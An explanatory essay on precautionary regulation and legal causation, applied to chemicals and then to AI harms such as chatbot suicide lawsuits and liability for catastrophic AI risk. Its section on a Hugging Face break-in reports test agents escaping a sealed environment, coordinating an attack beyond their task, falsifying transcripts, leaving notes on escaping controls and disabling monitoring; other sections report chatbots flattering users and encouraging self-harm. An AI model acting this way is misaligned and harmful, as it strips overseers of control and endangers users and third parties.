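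The court gave weight to the fact that resistance is practically irreversible. Danish doctors did not yet use this class of antibiotics, but if they needed it later, it might no longer work. Segnana approves of leaving the final decision to politicians, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide whether society should accept it. This argument is persuasive as long as judges enforce the requirement to give proper reasons. Otherwise, a government could use precaution as a pretext for banning a foreign competitor's product.

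In a companion case, the committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the court upheld the ban on that drug because it considered evidence about other antibiotics sufficient.

### The EU's proposed PFAS restriction

Regulators now want to apply similar reasoning to a much larger group. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a family. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. The main argument for treating them together is that they, or the substances they turn into, are so persistent that if one later proves harmful, removing it from groundwater will be expensive.

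In March 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee decided that existing rules were inadequate and further EU-wide action was needed. A separate committee on costs and alternatives published a draft opinion the same month supporting some exemptions. However, Covington's *ECHA Launches a New Public Consultation on a Proposed Universal Ban* (2026) reports that the two committees would remove or shorten many of the exemptions in the original proposal, which could affect medicines and medical devices.

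Campaigners want few exemptions, all with strict time limits, and cite the precautionary principle where uncertainty remains (EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026)). The cost committee's final opinion is due by the end of 2026. The Commission will then draft a restriction, and member states will vote on it (JD Supra's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Proposed REACH Restriction Proposal for PFAS*).

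If a manufacturer sues, judges will have to decide whether the chemicals' persistence, together with evidence about a few members of the family, establishes a real risk from the others. The bacitracin ruling helps the regulators, but it covered one drug that already had well-studied relatives. The restriction would be easier to defend for non-stick pans, which have substitutes, than for a heart implant that has none.

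### When is it worth acting?

In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright weighed the probability of harm together with its severity but set no threshold. A simple rule sets the threshold at the cost of acting:

**Act if *p* × *H* > *C***

A regulator that weighs expected harm against cost should ban a product when the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm a ban would avoid if it is, exceeds the cost of the ban. Suppose a ban on a solvent would save 200 lives if the solvent causes cancer, and switching to another solvent would cost $60 million. Valuing each life at $10 million makes the avoidable harm $2 billion. At a 5% probability that the solvent causes cancer, the expected harm is $100 million, so the regulator should ban it. At 2%, the expected harm is $40 million, so the regulator should leave it alone. The threshold is 3% ($60 million divided by $2 billion), far below the 50% that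 a plaintiff needs in court.

*H* includes only harm that the ban would avoid. If the replacement solvent would kill 150 people, a ban would save only 50 lives, and the threshold would rise to 12%.

Now suppose the probability is 5% and a $2 million study would show in two years whether the chemical is harmful. If a tenth of the deaths would result from exposure during those two years, waiting costs $10 million in expected harm, $2 million for the study and an expected $3 million for a later ban. If the chemical instead builds up in groundwater and the two years of use would cause four-fifths of the deaths, the expected harm from waiting rises to $80 million.

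| Choice | Expected cost if harm builds up slowly | Expected cost if most harm comes early |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban now | $60 million | $60 million |
| Never ban | $100 million | $100 million |
| Wait for the study | $15 million | $85 million |

The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, though a regulator also has reason to wait if the costs of acting can't be recovered. If the company could switch back cheaply after a reassuring study, an immediate ban would cost less than $60 million. Waiting is valuable only if someone runs the study and the regulator acts on it.

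In 1976, American health officials had to decide whether to act before the danger was clear, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix and one of them died. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until they knew more. The director of the federal disease agency and some colleagues rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, the flu had arrived when only about a quarter of the doses had been given. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and some people suffered a paralysing illness after the injection.

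The 1957 and 1968 pandemics had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses that large, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. The officials turned out to be wrong about the flu, but their decision may still have been reasonable.

The rule gives no clear answer when nobody knows the probability. If estimates for the solvent run from 0.1% to 20%, the expected harm is anywhere from $2 million to $400 million. A cautious regulator could compare the worst mistake each choice might lead to. Banning a harmless solvent wastes $60 million, while allowing a deadly one costs $1.94 billion more than banning it. That comparison favours a ban, but it would also favour banning anything that someone can imagine killing 200 people. Courts therefore have good reason to demand some evidence before anyone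 calculates expected harm. If the imagined harm is $2 trillion, the rule favours a ban at any probability above 0.003%, and no study of the solvent could distinguish that probability from one ten times smaller.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which tells regulators to prevent any possible risk to health even if the evidence is weak and prevention is expensive, contradicts itself. If a solvent might be harmful, the principle forbids leaving it on sale. But it also forbids banning the solvent, because the substitute may be toxic or may catch fire. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and ignore the dangers of avoiding them.

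The judges in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* faulted EPA for ignoring the cancer risk from substitutes when it banned asbestos. Caution in drug approval can also cause harm. A regulator who approves a deadly drug can expect a public inquiry, but people who die waiting for an effective drug usually never learn that it could have saved them.

Sunstein accepts that milder versions, such as the Rio wording, escape this objection. The philosopher Per Sandin and colleagues replied in 2002 that regulators can also require the same quality of evidence for every risk, so that a speculative danger from the substitute does not cancel a well-supported one from the solvent. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel adds that a regulator should reject any precaution that fails the regulator's own standard and look for one that meets it.

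Regulators can often guard against two competing risks at once. In the late 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. They required less nitrite and the addition of a form of vitamin C, which blocks the carcinogens from forming. Where no such option exists, regulators have to compare the risks on both sides, and calling for "precaution" does not help them do it. Sunstein's argument defeats a principle that considers only one side, but it leaves the EU's rule in *Pfizer* largely intact.

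### Counting the false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, examined 88 alleged examples of regulators acting on a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the examples came from a few books by critics of regulation.

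The review counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four of the 88 cases qualified: swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence was still unclear for another third. The rest included scares that no regulator had acted on, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

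The list is a collection of complaints, not a random sample of regulations, so its share of false alarms (four out of 88, or under 5%) is not the error rate of precautionary regulation. Critics presumably chose the best examples they knew, which should have raised the number of false alarms. But they also listed many scares that led to no regulation and so could not count as false alarms. If we include only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, the share of false alarms rises to about 12%.

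The definition also lowers the count. Companies have little reason to fund more research on a banned product, so a harmless one may stay in the unclear group forever. Bendectin would not count either, because its maker withdrew it over lawsuits, not on a regulator's orders. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review, that the reviewers called risks real on disputed evidence, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values.

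Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They still conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", which is more than their sample can support. They do show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since so many of the entries were real dangers.

### Using a regulator's finding in court

If a regulator restricts a solvent as a carcinogen, a neighbour suing its producer can show the jury the decision to help prove that the company knew, or should have known, of the danger from that date. But the company can use the publicity around the decision to argue that she had reason to suspect the solvent and should have sued sooner.

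A regulator's finding that a substance is hazardous may not be enough to prove in a lawsuit that it can cause the claimant's disease (general causation). In 1996 a US federal appeal court rejected expert testimony that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise hospital equipment, had caused a maintenance worker's brain cancer. Several agencies had classified the gas as a carcinogen, but the court said that agencies act on less proof than a damages claim requires. Under a 2016 US law on chemicals, no finding by the Environmental Protection Agency can by itself decide a private lawsuit for either side.

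Specific causation is even harder to prove. Suppose OSHA finds that the solvent gives one worker in 1,000 kidney cancer, and that 15 in every 1,000 would get it anyway. The risk is significant under Stevens's example, but the relative risk is only 16/15, or 1.07, so the probability that the solvent caused any one worker's cancer is about 6%. A regulator can therefore be right to restrict the solvent even though every worker who sues over it loses.

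A claimant has a stronger case if the producer broke a safety rule. Many American courts treat the violation as negligence if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that the product was defective. In both systems, whether the product caused the injury remains a separate question.

Regulators' findings carry some weight with juries, so people with lawsuits try to influence those findings. *The EPA's March to Ban Asbestos*, a paper from IADC, an association of defence lawyers, reports that an expert who often testifies for asbestos claimants sent EPA a 216-page document in 2017. He had prepared it with a claimants' lawyer, and he also used it as his report in court. Manufacturers lobby the agency as well. A judge should therefore ask what evidence a finding rests on, and whether the witness citing it helped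 to write it.

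## AI harms already in court

Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, before any American regulator had decided whether chatbots make people ill. By November 2026, at least nine states were suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harm to its users. California was also suing it over a cyberattack by its AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.

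Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide may have the full conversations, but they must still show that the chatbot's words changed what the child did. In the cyberattack, the cause of the damage is fairly clear from the records, so the argument is mostly about whether OpenAI should have expected and prevented it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a schoolboy in Florida, started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk to fictional characters voiced by a language model. His mother, Megan Garcia, says his mental health then declined severely. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media, according to Quimbee, which summarises cases for law students. Sewell's parents took away his phone. Five days later, in February 2024, he found it, had a last exchange with one of the characters and died by suicide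 moments afterwards.

Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims arising from its defects, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

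Her distinction is hard to apply. If a chatbot agrees with a deluded user, the agreement is an idea, but the tendency to agree comes from how the company trained the model. Judge Kuhl faced a similar problem with recommendation algorithms in the social media cases.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's facts were true, so she did not decide what caused Sewell's death. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, and no jury considered the question. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is still arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

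### What a transcript can prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

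OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. He had also told it that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

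Both sides rely on the same transcript, which is much better evidence of exposure than most claimants have. The solvent maker's neighbour would have to estimate how much vapour she breathed over ten years, but a chat log records the time and exact words of every exchange. It also identifies the producer, while most daughters of women who took DES could not identify the company that made the drug.

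The transcript is also evidence of what OpenAI could have known. If ChatGPT told Adam to get help more than 100 times, OpenAI's software responded to signs of danger each time. These automatic replies make it harder to argue that the danger was undetectable, though they don't show that any employee knew about him.

No one can tell from the transcript what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. He might have died anyway, or he might have talked to a friend. An expert could feed his messages into a safer version of the model and compare its replies, but could not learn how Adam would have responded to them. His parents do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of his death, because California law requires only that it was a substantial factor. Even so, Adam's years of earlier suicidal thoughts give the company a strong alternative explanation.

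Allan Brooks's case has less of this difficulty. In his amended complaint, Tech Justice Law (2025), a group that represents people suing AI companies, says that he had no history of mental illness before ChatGPT drew him into delusions that cost him money and damaged his reputation. If so, jurors can compare his mental health before and after he used ChatGPT. But some people develop a first delusion without ever using a chatbot, so his experts may still need to explain why the timing was not a coincidence.

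### What is known about users in general

There is little research on whether chatbots increase suicide or psychosis among their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether they felt better or worse afterwards.

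In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI also published a four-week experiment with 981 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether participants used voice or text and what kinds of conversation they had. They didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

A very popular product will have users who die by suicide even if it is harmless. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year. Lawyers could therefore find many distressing transcripts whether or not the chatbot had caused any deaths.

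Now suppose ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%. It would cause 3,600 deaths a year, but the relative risk would be 1.05, and the probability that it caused any given death would be just under 5%. Even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused overall, it could still be responsible for a particular death, so the company could not defeat Adam's parents' claim merely by showing that ChatGPT helps most people.

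Judges have not yet decided how much general evidence of causation these families need. OpenAI can argue, as drug companies do, that a few cases do not prove a product can cause harm. The families can answer that everyone already knows words can push a vulnerable person towards suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to kill himself, and prosecutors did not need epidemiological evidence that text messages can cause suicide. The families' answer is persuasive where a chatbot plainly encouraged someone to die, but weaker where the complaint is that months of friendly conversation made a user more isolated.

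Most of the private cases are at an early stage, and no chatbot injury case appears to have reached a verdict. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

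### The states against ChatGPT

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint has ten counts, covering deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). No court appears to have ruled on the request.

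Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. The states claim breaches of consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

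The eight states are following New Mexico, which used similar claims to win $942 million in orders against Meta. They do not have to prove why any user fell ill, but they must show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and a general promise to take safety seriously is hard to prove false. A transcript shows that a safeguard failed once, but the states will need OpenAI's internal tests to show whether it knew how often that happened. Florida must also prove what caused people's injuries, because it has brought negligence and strict liability counts.

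Foreseeability matters most when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company that can scan its users' conversations is better placed to foresee harm than a cigarette maker was, but scanning can also flag many innocent people. If one user in a million were planning an attack, and a filter caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 792 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people among 800 million users. So many false alarms are a good reason not to report every flagged user to the police, but a poor reason for the chatbot to keep helping someone whose messages have become alarming.

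### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. OpenAI said no customer data were affected, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

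OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another organisation work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

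The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. If Hugging Face sued for the cost of the clean-up, it would not need epidemiological evidence to account for a background rate of break-ins or rule out other causes, because this break-in would not have happened without OpenAI's agents.

The records do have faults. Unlike a solvent, an AI agent can alter the record of what it did, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Some activity was also missing from the data, and there was so much to read that METR left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. These faults cast little doubt on who attacked Hugging Face, but they could matter in a case that depended on one agent's actions.

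### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed some of their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

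OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That claim helps the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also suggests the problem was foreseeable. Following normal practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tug owners supplied them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

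OpenAI has a better argument if it says it expected an agent to escape occasionally, but not hundreds of agents to organise an attack. American courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Here the harm was a break-in by software that OpenAI was testing for its ability to break in, so the argument may not succeed.

OpenAI also cannot easily blame the agents, which are not legal persons and have no money to pay damages. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In the Florida State cases, by contrast, a human chose to commit the crime.

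California is relying on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Rhode Island's lead-paint case failed partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint, but OpenAI was running these agents itself. The nuisance claim's weak point is that it requires interference with a right shared by the public, and the July attack was on one company. The state answers that further tests could endanger anything connected to the internet. A judge who accepts this might order changes because of a potential threat, as the Eighth Circuit did over the waste in Lake Superior.

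Such an order would probably matter more than the fines. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the judge counted misleading statements or misled customers, and the state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations.

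### Who holds the evidence

Chatbot companies hold users' conversations as well as their own internal files. Megan Garcia told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies was treating her son's last messages as trade secrets and had not let her read them. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. OpenAI (2025) later said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. There are good reasons to keep a dead teenager's conversations private, but they are stronger when his family makes the choice.

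METR also depended on OpenAI. It agreed to let the company redact non-public information from the report, but says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions without a note in the text. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The report's scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR admits it weighed the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, though it stands by its conclusions. Its findings are not binding on anyone, unlike those of the C8 Science Panel, which bound DuPont in court.

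The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI's records on the July break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 states. The states said in their letter that an agent had left notes for later agents on how to escape OpenAI's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

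California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. It also says the company answered its subpoenas mainly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. The gap does not prove concealment, since some incidents may have been minor or still under investigation. But outsiders cannot check whether they were, because OpenAI has the records and decides what to publish.

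The California Attorney General also alleges that, since the July break-in, OpenAI and outsiders have identified similar attacks by its agents, including some on foreign government databases that stored sensitive health information. It matters when OpenAI learned of each attack. If it knew at the time and kept quiet, it withheld knowledge of a danger from the people affected, as DuPont did when it found PFOA in its neighbours' water. If it discovered an attack only when it later reviewed its records, its monitoring had failed, and better disclosure would not have fixed that.

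OpenAI has still published far more about its failures than 3M or DuPont did, and California is using some of it against the company. The state's complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could disable their monitoring. A company that had investigated less carefully or kept its findings private would have given the state less to cite. Wagner described this incentive against doing research, which creates evidence for the other side.

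METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, The Decoder reports. American law on air accidents reduces the conflict between investigations and lawsuits by barring the safety board's conclusions as evidence in damages claims, while keeping the facts it collects available. A similar rule for AI would make companies less afraid of an investigator's opinion without hiding the logs from people they had harmed. It would work only if companies had to hand over the logs, because those with the most to hide would stay out of a voluntary system.

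### The four dates

| Event | Chatbots and mental harm | Break-ins by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 2023 | About 2018 for AI cyberattacks in general |
| First internal knowledge | 2025 at the latest | Disputed |
| First lawsuit | 2024 | 2026 |
| First lasting payment | 2026, amount undisclosed | None known |

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He offered this as a conjecture, so a stricter test of when the hazard was known would give a later date. In May 2025, after withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much, OpenAI wrote that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. Adam Raine had died a month earlier, so his parents will need older documents to prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

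Garcia sued eight months after her son's death and settled about fifteen months later. Limitation periods have mattered little so far because these injuries occur within months of exposure and the families usually find the conversations soon afterwards. But her settlement did not establish that a chatbot can cause a suicide, so the next family will still have to prove it. In the Parkersburg litigation, by contrast, a science panel settled general causation for thousands of later claims.

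## AI harms that have not yet happened

Nobody can claim damages for the AI disasters that many researchers fear most, because they have not happened. There are no records of them like the transcript Adam Raine's parents can show a jury, or the logs investigators have of the Hugging Face break-in. The fears concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and agents built on it. Such systems might help someone make a biological weapon. Agents might escape human control and do enormous damage, and some experts think they could cause human extinction.

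A claimant must have suffered a loss to recover damages, and nobody has yet suffered one from these harms. Doll and Hill could calculate the relative risk of smoking by comparing smokers with non-smokers, but there is no comparable population of societies, some with frontier AI and some without, to study. Judges can sometimes order a company to stop an activity that threatens harm, as the Eighth Circuit did over the waste in Lake Superior, but in that case fibres from the waste were already in a city's drinking water.

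### A loss bigger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

**Expected harm = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion**

**Expected liability = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion**

The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes the company account for only a tenth of the harm it risks. If six months of extra safety work would remove the danger for $30 billion, the work would be well worth the money for society. But a company that considered only its own liability would skip it, because the work would save the company only $10 billion.

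Even $10 billion overstates the expected liability, which would fall to $5 billion if the victims had only an even chance of proving their case. An AI company might also have less to pay with after a disaster, because much of its value lies in its software, reputation and staff, who might leave. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once damages exceed what a company can pay, it has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm. A $10 trillion disaster would cost its shareholders no more than a $1 trillion one, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

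Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. He concluded that Google's and Microsoft's owners could, but smaller companies probably could not. He had doubts about Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company that size could probably pay a $20 billion judgment, but not one of $10 trillion.

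### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. His first proposal, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is strict liability for some AI harms. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks judges could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way.

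His second change concerns punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that is running a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the same willingness to deceive people might have led to something far worse, and Weil would make the company pay for that risk too. His formula for one claimant's share of the punitive damages is:

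**S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)**

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the claimant's ordinary damages, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total ordinary damages expected from the system. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much the catastrophic risk would fall if the company took precautions against this claimant's injury, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

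In the earlier example, *N* is $90 billion, the part of the expected harm that the company would never pay. Suppose a patient's injuries are valued at $10 million of a $200 million total, and that preventing this kind of deception would reduce the catastrophic risk twice as much as preventing the average injury. The patient would receive $90 billion × 0.05 × 2, or $9 billion.

That is 900 times the patient's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. Judges also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that changing these rules is a lot to ask of judges and thinks legislation is more likely to change them. A legislature could also announce the rule in advance, without waiting for a case as judges must.

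The scheme also depends on near misses. For the company to expect to pay $90 billion, the total award must be $180 billion if the chance of a near miss is 50%, and $1.8 trillion if it is 5%. The second award is more than the company is worth, so the original problem returns. Weil concedes that his plan would not work very well if companies expected few near misses. He also recognises that a company might train its systems to avoid small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. The *E* terms are meant to remove the reward for doing that, but a jury would need good estimates of them.

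Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that juries could produce such estimates. He expects their figures to vary widely, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil answers that juries need to be right only on average, because companies respond to the amount they expect to pay. Juries can estimate an injured worker's losses from wage records, but they have no such records for the probability of extinction, so nobody can tell whether their estimates of it would be right on average.

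Weil has a better reply in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, where he points out that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of that risk. Regulators would have the same trouble estimating it as juries, although they could make one estimate for everybody. He also thinks liability has an advantage over regulation because the company, which has most of the experts, has to work out how to make an AI system safe, so officials don't need to know how. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects other scholars' view that lawsuits are a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives.

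Trout would charge companies a fee each time they train a powerful model, based on a survey of experts. Experts would earn more for answers that were more common than the other experts had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. Because companies would pay before any harm occurred, the plan would not require a claimant or a near miss. But a survey cannot supply missing data, and the experts can all be wrong even if they answer honestly.

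### Who would insure it?

Weil would also require AI companies to carry more liability insurance as their systems became more capable. A company could not train or release a dangerous system unless an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. This would help if the company's executives were reckless or too optimistic.

But Trout puts the most commercial cover any company can buy at about $20 billion, which is 0.2% of a possible $10 trillion loss. AI companies appear to have far less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million, and that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

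*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues from the history of cyberattack insurance that insurers are also poorly placed to make AI companies safer. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires to judge a customer's security and often set premiums by its revenue or industry, so a company that improved its defences might pay no less. Some lawyers sent by insurers to manage investigations did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a claimant obtained the record.

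Trout accepts that ordinary insurance would do little, and wants developers to be required to insure only against catastrophes. He would prefer a few large developers to jointly own a specialised insurer, which would have the expertise and the incentive to inspect them. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and the law limits their total liability. But Trout points out that the government used to set the fees for its own nuclear cover by a plant's power output, so the fees gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

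Another proposal, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI companies jointly pay any damages that one of them could not afford, with the riskiest companies paying most. This would give each company a reason to watch the others, but five companies worth $1 trillion each could still pay only half of a $10 trillion loss. None of these schemes can replace liability, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it will never have to pay. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make the point that insurance probably won't work without liability.

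Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should first make companies report risks and incidents, which would give insurers and regulators the data they lack.

### The dispute over evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

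Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demands for more evidence helped tobacco and oil companies delay regulation for decades. They quote three calls for caution and invite readers to guess the source of each: a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. They also found that Bommasani's article did not disclose five co-authors' ties to technology companies.

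The complaint about missing disclosures is fair. The guessing game is weaker evidence, because Merrell Dow could correctly have said much the same about Bendectin.

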